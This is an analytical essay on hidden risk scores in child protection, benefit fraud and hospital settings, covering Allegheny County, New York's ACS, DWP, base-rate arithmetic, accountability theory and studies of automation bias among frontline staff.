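# Accountability when frontline staff act on risk scores they cannot see

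## Risk scores, frontline staff and accountability

A risk score is a number from a statistical model that estimates how likely a specified outcome is in a case or ranks the case against others. Child protection agencies use risk scores to identify children who may be in danger, benefits offices to identify claims that may be fraudulent, homelessness services to decide whom to help first, and hospitals to identify patients who may soon become seriously ill. Frontline staff act on these scores. They include caseworkers, investigators, outreach workers, nurses and others who deal with clients directly and use judgement in doing so.

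Frontline staff often act on a risk score that they cannot see. The Department for Work and Pensions' *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) describes a model used in Britain to pick out requests for advance benefit payments that look like fraud. The employee who reviews such a request gets no risk rating and does not learn that a model sent it. A score is hidden, in this sense, when it affects which cases staff handle, or how they handle them, but they cannot see its value. Staff still have to decide what to do, and they may have to explain their decision to someone.

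### From a record to a doorstep

A hypothetical county offers home visits to families with a new baby. One of the mothers claimed food assistance two years ago, later spent a month in a shelter, and was once mentioned in a call to the child protection hotline. An investigator closed that case without action. Each event left a record in a different agency's database, and the county has linked the databases.

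The county's analysts have built a model, which here means a formula fitted to several years of past cases whose endings they already know. They chose the outcome it should predict: the placement of a child in foster care within two years. The fitting gave each item in the records a weight, roughly according to how strongly it went together with placement in the past. When the mother's records go in, the formula combines the weights that apply to her and returns a probability. The analysts convert that into a rank from 1 to 20, with a twentieth of all families in each rank. Hers is 19. (The scale is a real one. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania used it for its child protection hotline, as Veale (2019), in *Ethical Report Concerning Predictive Modelling in the Allegheny Babies and Families Project*, explains.)

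The county acts on the mother's score only if it reaches the threshold at which a case qualifies for attention. Managers can afford to visit one family in ten, so they set the threshold at 19. Software flags every case scored 19 or 20 as a "priority family", and a programme officer exports the flagged names and addresses to a work list. An outreach worker receives the list and knocks on the mother's door. The score and the records that produced it remain in the database.

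This sequence doesn't require sophisticated technology. DWP also has a tool that looks for urgent messages from benefit claimants. DWP's *Urgent Journal Messages* explains that the software searches each message for certain words and phrases, multiplies what it finds by weights to get a probability of urgency, and marks the message if that probability passes a chosen threshold.

The score need not be hidden from frontline staff. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in child protection, reproduces a screen that showed workers the score of every child named in a referral, with the highest score in large type. The screen also charted how often children at each score had entered foster care within two years. The invented county could give its outreach worker the same screen, but it gives her a list without scores.

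### Two decisions about one family

The county makes two decisions about the mother. Before she opens the door, it makes the selection decision, which is whether to look at, contact or review this person rather than somebody else. It then makes the case decision, which is what to do once the case is open. It can offer weekly visits, refer the family elsewhere, or close the file.

The Dutch government asked its data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, about software that picks out tax returns for manual checking. The authority's advice, *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten* (2024), treats selecting a return as a decision in its own right, separate from the later decision that sets the tax bill. The authority reasoned that selection can have serious practical effects, particularly if it keeps happening to the same people, even though it does not by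 itself change anyone's legal position. It added that a system that marks 1% of applications as risky has also profiled the other 99% as low-risk.

The outreach worker can defend her case decision from what she saw and heard in the house, but the selection decision rests on the score, the choice of outcome and the threshold, all of which other people settled before she got her list.

Selection also affects what the agency later believes about its clients. A worker who visits only flagged families will find problems only among them, however many there are elsewhere. Partly for this reason, Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) argue in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* that an agency that adds a predictive model to its intake process has changed its programme, and should judge the model by both the accuracy of its forecasts and what happens to people afterwards.

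### What a flag is worth

How much should the outreach worker conclude from a family being on her list? Suppose the model scores 1,000 families, and 50 of them will have a child placed in foster care if the county does nothing. The model flags 100 families, including 25 of those 50.

| | Placement will follow | Placement will not follow | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 25 | 75 | 100 |
| Not flagged | 25 | 875 | 900 |
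| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The outcome occurs in 50 of the 1,000 cases, so the base rate is 5%. The model flags 100 cases, and 25 of those flags are right, which gives a positive predictive value of 25%. The model catches 25 of the 50 outcomes, or 50%.

A manager has reason to be pleased with these figures. A random list of 100 families would contain about five that were heading for placement, and this one contains 25, so the model does five times as well as chance. (DWP says its own model is about three times as effective as random selection.) But three out of four families on the outreach worker's list are not heading for placement. If she takes "priority family" to mean "this child will probably end up in care", she will be wrong most of the time, even though the model is useful.

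Overall accuracy is a poor guide here. The model classifies 900 of the 1,000 families correctly, or 90%. A model that never flagged anyone would classify 950 correctly, or 95%, but would miss all 50 families it should have flagged.

Most flags are wrong mainly because the outcome is rare. The model wrongly flags only about 8% of the families who are not heading for placement, but there are 950 of them. Those wrong flags outnumber the correct ones because the model catches only half of a much smaller group. If the outcome were rarer, a smaller share of flags would be right, even if the model were just as good at telling the two groups apart. In the county that *Better Together?* covers, 3% of investigated children entered foster care within 90 days. At that rate, the invented model would catch 15 of 30 cases and wrongly flag about 77 others, so only about 16% of its flags would be right.

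The county could move the threshold. If it flagged 200 families, it might catch 35 of the 50 and flag the other 165 by mistake. Unless a model separates the two groups perfectly, somebody has to choose between missing more cases and flagging more people by mistake, and some models do badly on both. Liu and colleagues cite an outside test of a widely used hospital model for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model missed 67% of the patients who had sepsis, yet raised alerts for 18% of all hospital patients.

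A flag also omits information that the score contained. Suppose that 17 of the 50 families ranked 20 are heading for placement, as are eight of the 50 ranked 19. The risk is about one in three in the top rank and one in six in the rank below, but families in both ranks look identical on the work list.

DWP counts a referral from its model as correct when an employee then refuses the payment. Foster care placement is likewise a decision made by officials and courts, and is at best an imperfect sign of how a child was treated at home. In both cases the model predicts, at least in part, what staff will decide, so a flag that turns out "right" may only show that the people who handled the case afterwards made the same choices as their predecessors.

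### Why the worker still has a choice

Once the outreach worker is inside the house, the list is of little more use. She may leave a leaflet, offer weekly visits, find the family a cot, or report something she has seen. The American political scientist Michael Lipsky built a theory around this kind of discretion in *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980). He gave the name "street-level bureaucrats" to public employees who deal directly with citizens and have substantial discretion, among them teachers, police officers, judges, social workers and health workers. He argued that their separate decisions add up to the agency's real policy. For example, a law may promise support to families in difficulty, but the worker who visits decides what each family gets.

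Managers have often tried to remove this discretion. Lipsky thought they would keep failing, partly because the situations are too complicated to reduce to instructions. No police officer, for example, can carry a manual for every hostile encounter. The public also wants workers to be compassionate and respond to the particular person, as well as to be impartial. He thought that discretion also supports workers' self-regard and encourages clients to believe that the worker can help them. Adding rules does not necessarily reduce discretion. Welfare regulations had grown so long, and changed so often, that staff could apply them only selectively.

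Lipsky also describes frontline staff using their discretion to undermine a policy. In 1968 the Boston Housing Authority, under federal pressure to racially integrate its housing projects, ordered staff to offer applicants places only in the three projects with the most vacancies. Many employees objected, particularly on behalf of the elderly white tenants they had traditionally favoured. They told favoured applicants how to qualify as emergencies, while other people's files went missing and project managers failed to report vacancies, and the plan failed. Veale, drawing on Lipsky, accepts that frontline workers have tacit knowledge that is hard to put into rules, but also that they have prejudices and take mental shortcuts, and that statistical models are generally better than people at difficult predictions.

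Lipsky wrote that society was not prepared to leave decisions about people to "machines and programmed formats". When the score is hidden, the outreach worker keeps her discretion over the case decision but loses any say in the selection decision and the chance to notice when a selection makes no sense.

### What it means to be accountable

People often use "accountability" loosely to mean something close to good behaviour or openness. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens defines it more narrowly, as a relationship between an actor and a forum, which makes it possible to check whether accountability exists in a given place. The actor, who may be an official or a whole organisation, must explain and justify their conduct. The forum, which may be a person or an institution, can ask questions and pass judgement. The actor may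 face formal consequences, such as a fine, or informal ones, such as a ruined reputation.

An agency that publishes a description of its model on a website is transparent, but under this definition it is accountable only once a particular forum can question it and judge its answers. Bovens regards transparency as important groundwork for that. The definition also excludes instructions that managers issue in advance, which are a form of control, because accountability, on this view, comes mostly after the fact.

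A frontline worker answers to several forums that want different things, which Bovens calls the problem of "many eyes". The client wants to know why the worker came and what will happen next. The supervisor wants to know whether the worker followed procedure and got through the list. Professional peers, who include disciplinary bodies in occupations such as nursing, ask whether a competent colleague would have done the same. A court asks whether the decision was lawful. The public, usually through elected representatives and the press, tends to ask after something has gone wrong, and wants to know how the agency could have let it happen. Staff of private contractors also face demands from the market. *Serving Many Masters*, a study of food safety inspectors in Switzerland, adds the market to the state, the profession and society as sources of demands on the worker.

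These forums also differ in power. Courts and the public mostly deal with the agency or the minister at its head, who answers for the staff below. Clients meet the worker in person but have the least power. Bovens doubted that answering to clients and interest groups always amounts to full accountability, because these groups often cannot pass judgement or impose consequences.

In all of these settings, the actor owes both an explanation and a justification. An explanation is an account of what caused a decision or a score. A justification is a set of reasons, offered to someone entitled to ask, that show a decision was right or permissible. Telling the mother "Your rank was 19, and the county visits everyone ranked 19 or 20" would explain why a stranger is at her door, but it would not justify the visit. To justify it, the county would need to say why it may approach families based on a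 flag that is wrong three times in four. It might say that the visits are voluntary, that most families find them useful, and that missing a child in danger is far worse than making an unnecessary visit.

Answerability is the duty and the ability to give one's reasons and respond to challenges. When a score is hidden, the person with the duty may lack the ability. The outreach worker has to answer when the mother asks why the county chose her, but the worker has never seen the score. The analysts could look it up, but they will never meet the mother, and it may be nobody's job to make them reply. There is an accountability gap when someone is owed an answer and nobody is both obliged and able to give it. The worker can give good reasons for offering weekly visits, but she can truthfully explain why she came to this house only by saying that the name was on her list.

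## What is hidden, from whom, and for what stated reason

The outreach worker in the invented county at least knows that she is working from a list of "priority families". Some real caseworkers know less than that, and others know much more. An agency can conceal that it used a model, give staff a flag without the score behind it, or give them the score without explaining what went into it. It can also show the score to the employee who decides whether to open a case but withhold it from the colleague who takes the case over. Agencies defend these arrangements on different grounds, and a reason that supports one may not support another.

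### New York's unannounced reviews

New York City's child protection agency, the Administration for Children's Services (ACS), tells its caseworkers very little about the model it uses to score families under investigation. The agency's Office of Research Analytics launched the model in 2018 to estimate the chance that a child will be severely harmed. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from The Markup's *The NYC Algorithm Deciding Which Families Are Under Watch for Child Abuse*, for which the news outlet obtained the agency's internal technical audit. The model uses 279 variables to compare families with cases from 2013 and 2014 that ended with a child severely harmed.

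Some variables come from the agency's own history with the family, such as injuries caseworkers previously found, the number of calls about a child, and how long those calls lasted. Others include the mother's age, the number and ages of the siblings, the caretaker's physical and mental health, and the district where the family lives. Race is not one of the 279 variables, but according to the audit, some of them, including geography, "may act as partial proxies for race". In New York, people report Black families to ACS at seven times the rate of white families.

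ACS opens tens of thousands of investigations a year but can give only 200 or 300 a month a second look, which it calls "quality assurance". The model's scores determine which cases get this review. A senior specialist reviews the flagged case and may hold an "action meeting" with the investigators, where the specialist can direct them to take steps they might otherwise have skipped. The agency's spokesperson, Marisa Kaufman, said these steps can include interviews with relatives and others who know the family, referrals to services, and consultations with clinical experts or the agency's family court lawyers.

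ACS does not tell the family, the family's lawyers or the caseworker that the model flagged the case. A caseworker can therefore leave an action meeting with extra tasks without knowing that a score prompted the meeting. Nila Natarajan, whose organisation represents parents against ACS in court, said that nothing in the case material it receives even implies the use of such a tool. ACS had mentioned the model briefly in the city's required yearly reports on automated tools, but several lawyers and advocates who work on these cases first heard of it from The Markup's reporters.

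The audit found that the model predicted past harm more accurately than the agency's earlier criteria, such as whether the child was under one year old. It also found that predictions about the flagged cases "are more likely to be incorrect than correct", because so few cases end in severe harm. Improving the model would do little to change this. Suppose that 100 of the children under investigation in a year (an invented figure) will come to severe harm, and that ACS reviews 250 cases a month, or 3,000 a year. A model that flagged all 100 would still be wrong about the other 2,900, or 97% of its flags.

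Kaufman replied that "no predictive tool is entirely free from bias". She said that ACS mixes current and past data to avoid relying on historical patterns, and that it audits whether the model performs similarly across racial and ethnic groups. Staff, never a machine, decide on interventions, and only a small fraction of cases end with a child's removal. ACS has not studied whether the extra review changes the outcome of a case, and Kaufman said that it could not feasibly design an experiment to test this.

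The last reply is hard to accept, because a threshold lets the agency compare families just above it with families just below. A review of research on such tools by Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) also cites a randomised trial of one in Larimer County, Colorado. Severe harm may be too rare for either method to detect a difference, but ACS could at least count referrals, court filings and removals.

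The assurance that staff decide is true only of the case decision, because the model largely determines which few hundred families a month are selected for a specialist's attention. None of the replies The Markup printed includes a reason for keeping the flag from the caseworker.

### Who sees the Allegheny score

Allegheny County has published much more about its hotline tool, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which it has used since August 2016. When the county can choose whether to investigate a reported concern about a child, a call screener checks the names against official records and then runs the tool, which returns a score from 1 to 20.

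In 2018 the screener and the supervisor were both shown the highest score on the referral, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Family Screening Tool, Frequently-Asked Questions* (2018). By April 2024 the county had replaced the number with a label for some referrals at both ends of the scale. If the score is 18 to 20 and the household includes a child under 16, the screener sees "high-risk protocol", and the software sets the decision to "investigate" by default. If the score is 1 to 12 and every child is at least seven, the label is "low-risk protocol" and the default is to dismiss the report. Supervisors can override either default, and the department reports that they do so regularly. In all other cases the screener still sees the number.

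The county withholds the number in the cases where the score most influences the decision. At the top of the scale this hides almost nothing, because a screener who knows the rule can work out that the score was 18, 19 or 20. But showing a "protocol" with the decision already filled in, instead of a number, makes the score come across as close to an instruction rather than as one piece of evidence among several.

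Screeners who see the score may not know how it is calculated. According to the county's review of research, Kawakami and colleagues (2022) interviewed screeners and found that they did not know which data the tool used or how it weighted them, despite training from the county. Some reran the tool with slightly different data to see what changed the score. One asked a researcher to explain the system.

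Even the outcome that the score predicts can be unclear. The 2018 version calculated two scores for each child, one for the risk of foster care placement within two years if the county investigated and one for the risk of another report within two years if it did not. A screener who saw only the highest score, such as a 19, could not tell from it which child or which outcome it referred to. The county later stopped predicting new reports because a high score could reflect something other than serious abuse or neglect. The tool now estimates the probability that a judge will order a child's removal within two years. Yet the county's web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes the score as the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm" in that time. Some children suffer harm without being removed, so a screener who relies on the web page will misread the score.

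The sources agree that investigators do not see the score after screening. The Associated Press (2017) reported that the county did not share it with investigators who might visit the home, to avoid biasing them. The department's *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) describes the investigators and supervisors who decided whether to open a case as "blind to the score". The 2024 review states that neither the investigator nor any caseworker ever sees it.

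Hiding the scores from investigators also helped the county evaluate the tool. After the county introduced it, a larger share of the children whom screeners sent for investigation were found to need further help, which the evaluators measured mainly by whether the county opened a case. If investigators had seen the scores, they might simply have been opening more cases in response to high ones. Since they hadn't, the evaluators could conclude that screeners were sending them a different mix of families.

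### Benefit reviews in Britain

DWP hides both the risk rating and the model's role from the employees who review requests for advance payments. It also mixes the high-risk requests with a randomly sampled control group. It gives one reason for the whole arrangement, "to mitigate against human bias". Its public record of the model lists required training as not applicable, which is consistent with hiding the model's role from staff.

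DWP has done something similar with another fraud algorithm, which the campaign group Foxglove investigated for three years and suspected of targeting disabled people. *We forced the DWP to explain its benefits fraud algorithm* reports that caseworkers do not see the score and receive a randomised mix of high-scoring and low-scoring cases. Foxglove concluded that the algorithm did not influence the outcome of the review, and ended its legal case. That conclusion is reasonable for the caseworker's decision on each claim. It would hold for the choice of which claims to review only if high-scoring and low-scoring claims were equally likely to be selected, in which case DWP would have had little reason to score them except to test the algorithm.

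The department's newest experiment concerns Targeted Case Review, a programme that checks existing claims for Universal Credit, Britain's main benefit for people of working age. As recently as December 2024, DWP minister Andrew Western told Parliament in the written answer *Universal Credit* (2024) that the department did not use algorithmic risk scoring to choose these cases. It relied instead on automation and data matching, which compares a claim with other records. The results were poor. *DWP's Targeted Case Review*, by the charity Child Poverty Action Group (CPAG), notes that early in the programme the share of reviewed claims with something wrong was similar to the share in DWP's random samples. The National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) reports that reviewers found 20% of claims to be incorrect in 2024–25, below the department's expectation.

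In 2026 DWP disclosed that it was testing a machine learning model to pick claims for review. According to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*, the department says that the model helps officials prioritise cases, that a member of staff will always make the decision, and that some of the criteria must stay confidential to protect the integrity of the benefit system. The Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group, objected that only 21% of reviews find a payment error, which means many people go through an intrusive check for nothing. It added that earlier DWP tools had disproportionately flagged older people, disabled claimants and people from outside the UK. The civil liberties group Big Brother Watch complains in *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions' Rights at Risk* that claimants under review have to send in documents "with minimal explanation".

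It is unclear from the statements IBTimes UK reports whether reviewers in the trial will know that a model chose a claim, or whether DWP is mixing in claims chosen at random. The department hides the model and mixes in random cases for advances, but that does not show that it does either in the trial. If it has not mixed in random claims, a reviewer can infer from receiving a case that something about it looked wrong.

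### What a bare flag gives away

Staff can infer something about a family's risk from a flag alone. In the invented county, a family on the outreach worker's list has a 25% risk of a foster care placement, compared with 5% for families in general and about 2.8% (25 in 900) for families not on the list. Although the county hides every score from her, she can use the list to sort families into two groups, one with about nine times the risk of the other.

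Bayes' rule, which gives how much a piece of evidence should shift a belief, leads to the same result. The model flags 50% of the families who are heading for placement (25 of 50) and 7.9% of those who are not (75 of 950), so a flag is about 6.3 times as likely in the first group. The odds of placement before a flag are 1 to 19. Multiplying them by 6.3 gives odds of 1 to 3, or a 25% probability.

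She would have learned only a little more from the number. Flagged families ranked 20 are only about twice as likely as those ranked 19 to be heading for placement. A county that shows workers the flags but hides the numbers can't claim to have kept their judgement free of the model, because the flags give them most of the signal. The workers just can't see how uncertain that signal is.

New York's caseworkers may be in a similar position even without a flag. A summons to an action meeting suggests to the caseworker that someone senior thinks the case is dangerous. But the caseworker has no way to learn that the summons began with a prediction, and the agency's own audit found that predictions of this kind were wrong more often than right.

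To withhold the signal itself, an agency has to weaken the connection between being selected and being risky, which it can do by adding enough random cases. Suppose the county adds ten families, drawn at random from the 900 that the model did not flag, to the outreach worker's list of 100. The average risk on the list drops only from 25% to 23%. If the county adds 100 families instead, about 28 of the 200 on the list are heading for placement, and the average risk is 14%. DWP's record describes its blend without giving the proportions, so outsiders can't work out how much its reviewers could infer from a referral.

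Mixing in random cases also burdens the people selected. For an advance payment the burden may be small, since the median delay for a request that the model refers and an employee then approves is one day. A child protection investigation can be much more distressing. One New York mother told The Markup that she threw up from anxiety when ACS first came to her door, in a case that the agency eventually deemed unfounded. It would be hard to defend putting randomly chosen parents through that to keep investigators open-minded.

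Allegheny's arrangement avoids this drawback. Its investigators receive both high-scoring and lower-scoring referrals, which screeners send on for many reasons, so they can infer much less about a score from an assignment alone than the outreach worker can from her list. They can still infer something, because the default at the top of the scale makes high-scoring referrals more likely to reach them.

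### Gaming the model

The most familiar argument for secrecy is that people who know how a model works will get around it. For example, if fraudsters learn that it reacts to newly opened bank accounts, they will use old ones, and the model will keep flagging honest people who have just changed banks. DWP has withheld many details about the advances model from its public record, including the model's architecture, datasets and name, citing the law enforcement exemption in section 31 of the Freedom of Information Act. Computer Weekly reported in *DWP 'fairness analysis' reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* that when DWP released an internal fairness analysis from February 2024, officials blacked out which groups the system selected too often, saying people could use the information to game it.

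The argument that secrecy stops people from gaming the score is strong for exact weights and for details that an applicant can easily change or fake. It is weak for much of what child protection models use. A mother in Brooklyn can't change her age or the number of children she has, and she is unlikely to move to another district to lower a score she has never heard of.

DWP's later conduct also counts against the broader version. In July 2025 DWP published an assessment showing that the advances model was more likely to refer non-UK nationals than UK nationals. It also referred some age groups more often, even though those referrals were less often correct. Officials had earlier blacked out this sort of information. After publishing it, the department kept using the model and planned to retrain it.

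It is also unclear how much money the secrecy protects. Sam Trendall reported in *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (2026) that the model had directly saved less than £5 million in three years. DWP would say that this understates the benefit, since the department credits the model with helping to more than halve estimated fraud in advances.

Even if the risk of gaming justifies hiding the criteria from the public, it doesn't explain why DWP can't tell its own employee that a model referred the case in front of her. The model has already scored the request by the time she opens it, so nothing she learns can change the score. The department already trusts her with the claimant's personal information and with the decision to pay. DWP cites gaming only to justify secrecy towards the public, and it cites human bias to justify secrecy towards staff.

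Gaming could still happen through staff. The Boston housing officials Lipsky described coached the applicants they favoured on how to qualify as emergencies. Allegheny screeners reran the tool with altered data, and although they seem only to have wanted to understand it, this showed that people who both enter the data and see the score can find out what changes it. An agency therefore has some reason to keep exact weights from the staff who collect the inputs.

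Repeat applications create a further risk. DWP lets claimants make another request after a refusal, so a reviewer who told a fraudster the precise trigger would be helping with the second attempt. Both risks come from disclosing weights and thresholds, so they give DWP no reason to conceal that a model was involved or to withhold a discrepancy that the reviewer would need to check anyway.

### Sparing people a label

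A second argument for hiding scores is that a high score can keep affecting how staff see a person. An investigator who has read a score of 20 may see neglect in an untidy kitchen that she would otherwise have ignored, and if the score stays in the file, the next caseworker may do the same. Allegheny and DWP both describe this as a concern about bias. Part of the concern is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it.

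Allegheny's choice of when to score families also limits how many of them are labelled. According to *Ethical Analysis* (Dare and Gambrill, 2017), the county and its researchers decided to score families when somebody calls the hotline, rather than when a child is born. Scoring at birth could have given a score to parents nobody had ever complained about.

Blind review can also help an agency find faults in a model, as the fairness assessment of the advances model shows. DWP found the fault in the model's treatment of certain age groups because employees, who could not see the ratings, refused fewer of those groups' requests than the ratings implied. Employees who saw a high rating might have deferred to it and refused more requests, which would have made the referrals look correct. An agency that evaluates a model against staff decisions needs at least a sample of those decisions to be made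 independently of the model.

Still, a family can remain labeled even if its caseworker never sees the score. Jasmine Mitchell, the New York mother who described her anxiety, went through two investigations that ACS deemed unfounded. "I'm still in the database," she told The Markup. Calls to ACS add to a family's score even if the agency drops the case, so an old accusation can help trigger a new review even when no caseworker has read the score. If the concern is stigma, limiting how long the agency keeps such records and what the model may use from them would help her more than hiding the score from caseworkers.

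A flag alone may also stigmatise a family more than the number would. "High-risk protocol" sounds like a finding about the family, while a statement that one in four families with this flag goes on to have a child placed in care makes clear that three in four do not.

The argument therefore works best for an arrangement like Allegheny's, where the investigator sees no flag on the family. The investigator has a specific allegation to examine and a home to visit, and can form a view without the score. The outreach worker in the invented county has no allegation to examine, and without the score or its basis she knows only that somebody has marked the family as a priority.

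### Protecting investigations and people

Agencies also have reason to keep some investigations secret while they are under way. A claimant who hears that DWP suspects a false address can prepare a story, and a violent parent who hears that a teacher has spoken to ACS may punish the child. These are good reasons not to warn the person under suspicion, but they don't apply to the investigator, who routinely knows things that the family doesn't.

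Concerns about tipping people off also stop applying with time. Once the investigator has visited, the family knows about the investigation, and after the case closes there is nothing left to tip anyone off about. An agency may still want to protect a method that it will use on other people, but then it is relying on the gaming argument again and should have to answer the objections to it.

If anything, safety is a reason to tell staff more. ACS built its model to find children at risk of severe injury and directs its specialists to the families who score highest, so it can hardly claim that the same information is irrelevant to the person who goes into the home. ACS could answer that the specialist passes on whatever is useful as instructions, such as to ask about an old injury or ring the school, and that these help more than a number that is usually wrong. That is a fair answer if the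 specialist also explains the reasons for the instructions, because an investigator who knows why she is asking about an injury can recognise a good explanation.

Whether or not ACS intends it, keeping the flag from caseworkers also makes the model harder to challenge in individual cases. Caseworkers can't record a flag they don't know about, so it is less likely to appear in the case notes that parents' lawyers later obtain. This effect lasts long after the investigation is over and no longer needs protection.

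In Britain, Andrew Western told Parliament in a January 2025 written answer, *Social Security Benefits*, that the department's Personal Information Charter explains to claimants how it uses machine learning to detect fraud and error. Anyone refused an advance can read the charter, but the employee who refused it could not tell them whether a model had flagged their request.

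## Whether seeing a score distorts staff judgement

Allegheny County and DWP both say that they hide scores to keep staff unbiased. The reasoning behind this has four steps:

1. Staff who see a score will lean on it.
2. If they lean on it, the evidence they gather will be less independent of the model.
3. This loss is greater than whatever the score would add to their judgement.
4. The agency should therefore hide the score from them.

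The first three steps are claims about how people behave, and researchers have tested parts of them, mostly on staff doing their real jobs.

### What independence is worth

Suppose an investigator in the invented county visits all 100 flagged families without knowing their scores. Of these families, 25 are heading for a foster care placement. She finds cause for concern in 15 of those 25 homes and in 12 of the other 75. Her visits give the county a lot of information that the model couldn't, because 15 of the 27 families she worries about (56%) are heading for placement, compared with 25% of all flagged families.

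Now suppose she knows the scores, and they lead her to read danger into ambiguous signs. She worries about 20 of the 25 families heading for placement and 40 of the other 75. She has caught five more of the 25, but only a third of the families she worries about (20 of 60) are heading for placement, not much more than the flag alone implied. A supervisor who sees a high score and a worried investigator will probably count them as two pieces of evidence, although the worry now largely repeats the score.

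The score might instead prompt her to ask about something she would have missed. If she then worries about 20 of the 25 families and still only 12 of the others, 63% of her concerns (20 of 32) are right. Whether the county should show her the score depends on which effect is more likely.

### How far staff lean on a score

Much of the research on automation bias has studied pilots in highly automated cockpits. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes two forms of the bias: omission errors, in which someone fails to act because the system has not flagged a problem, and commission errors, in which someone acts on a wrong output despite having information that contradicts it. The paper also describes the opposite failing, algorithm aversion, in which people ignore a system after seeing it make mistakes, even when it would do better than they would.

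A software fault in Allegheny County's hotline tool accidentally provided a test of both errors. For a time, it replaced some of the model's inputs with zeros, so screeners sometimes saw a score that was too low or too high. De-Arteaga and her co-authors later compared the displayed scores with the correct ones for 11,802 referrals. Screeners were evidently using something other than the displayed score. Among referrals with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they sent for investigation almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, but only about 30% of the rest.

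Staff also resisted some false alarms. At the time, a high enough placement score produced a "mandatory" label, and a screener needed a supervisor's approval to close the referral. Even so, staff investigated only 66% of all labelled referrals, and 57% of those labelled by mistake. They investigated 45% of referrals overall, so the label may have led them to investigate some cases they would otherwise have closed, although the mislabelled referrals were probably riskier than average anyway.

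One weakness of this evidence is that some scores changed on recalculation because the records had changed as a case developed, and an investigation adds to the records. In a few referrals, screeners may therefore appear to have overridden a score that was wrongly low, when in fact the investigation raised the score afterwards. De-Arteaga and colleagues thought these changes mattered much less than the software fault. They also pointed out that screeners could open the underlying records and had learned to do so before the tool existed.

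Cheng and Chouldechova (2022), in *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, found that newer Allegheny screeners' decisions followed the score more closely than those of colleagues who had done the job without it. The newer screeners seemed no worse at compensating for the faulty scores. Still, staff who have never worked without scores may be less likely to resist them.

Seeing inaccurate risk scores can worsen clinicians' decisions. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) gave 259 hospital clinicians written cases based on real patients with acute respiratory failure, a dangerous difficulty in breathing. Pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease can each cause it, alone or in combination, so each case required three treatment decisions, one for each condition. The clinicians handled three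 cases unaided and six with an AI model that rated the likelihood of each condition from 0 to 100. When shown a set of predictions that were nearly all wrong, clinicians made the correct decision 50% of the time, compared with 62% without the model.

This is clearly automation bias, but the clinicians were far from following the model blindly. About 11% of the predictions in that set were correct, so a clinician who copied every one would have been right equally often. The clinicians' accuracy fell roughly a quarter of the way from its unaided level to that figure. The comparison leaves out the conditions that the model got right, so it can't show whether the model made clinicians more or less accurate overall.

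Seeing a risk score hardly changed the judgements of child protection teams in Douglas County, Colorado. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) analysed transcripts of team meetings about 207 reports of maltreatment. Some teams, chosen at random, could see a score from 1 to 20. These teams looked at the score only after they had read the family's records and the new report, discussed them and reached a view.

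The researchers found only two referrals in which a high score changed the outcome, and in both the team looked more closely at evidence it already had because of the score. In one, the team had planned to close a report of physical abuse that lacked crucial details. After seeing a score of 16, they reconsidered the child's cuts, which might have been scratches, and one worker argued that nobody had ruled out abuse. In the other, the team had planned to close a report of sexual abuse because the child already had an open referral. After seeing a score of 20, they contacted the colleagues handling that referral and proposed a single investigation.

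Eiermann and colleagues found no detectable relationship between the scores and the teams' decisions, even though the teams may have been more careful than usual because the tool was new and they knew researchers were filming them. Workers called mid-range scores "useless" because they had to choose between two options and an 8 or a 12 favoured neither.

Even if the workers' decisions had tracked the scores, that wouldn't have proved they were relying on the tool, as an experiment at a selective US university shows. Admissions officers saw a score from 1 to 10 beside each application, and the admission rate rose steadily with that score, as it would if they were deferring to it. But Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, had built two models of similar accuracy. For each of 19,545 applications, they chose at random which model's score the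 officers saw. The models disagreed about 73% of the applicants, by two points on average.

If officers were relying on the score, an applicant's likelihood of admission should have risen when officers saw the higher of the two scores. It rose by 0.42 percentage points, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.21). Admissions therefore rose steadily with score mostly because officers favoured the same applicants that the models scored highly.

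The result does not rule out a modest influence. The university admitted only about 4% of the applicants whom the models disagreed about, and the estimate is compatible with an effect of up to about one percentage point, a quarter of that rate. Officers also always saw some score, so Lee and colleagues could not tell whether seeing a score at all changed how officers read an application.

*Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) examines another American county, where software could display scores in morning screening meetings but not in afternoon ones, which is close to a natural experiment. The evidence is weaker than the size of the dataset suggests, because the main estimates use only 6,845 of about 130,000 records from 2020 to 2023, with one record for each child in each referral. With the score, teams were less likely to take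 up low-risk and medium-risk referrals. The difference was about 14 percentage points in the simplest analysis and about nine after the researchers adjusted for supervisor, date and type of case. They found no similar effect on high-risk referrals.

Their abstract describes comparing mornings and afternoons before and after the tool arrived, which would have ruled out a long-standing difference between the two sets of meetings. But they explain later in the paper that unreliable timestamps made it impossible to separate the meetings in the earlier period. Once the tool was in use, morning teams took up 48% of referrals and afternoon teams 37%, the opposite of what one would expect if the score mainly screened families out. The meetings also handled somewhat different kinds of reports, so it is hard to know how much of the nine points to credit to the score.

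Any effect faded, even though more teams were consulting the tool. Haim and Vaithianathan suggest that workers had either absorbed what the scores would show or begun to disregard them. Either would be bad news for the agency that paid for the tool, but a decline in how much staff respond to a score is not an obvious reason to hide it from them.

The clinicians relied on predictions much more than the screening teams did, but the settings differ in too many ways to single out one cause. The clinicians worked alone on written cases, and the model's output addressed the same question they had to answer. The screening teams worked together on real families and knew about the new allegation, which the model did not use. In Douglas County, the teams had also agreed on a decision before anyone looked at the score.

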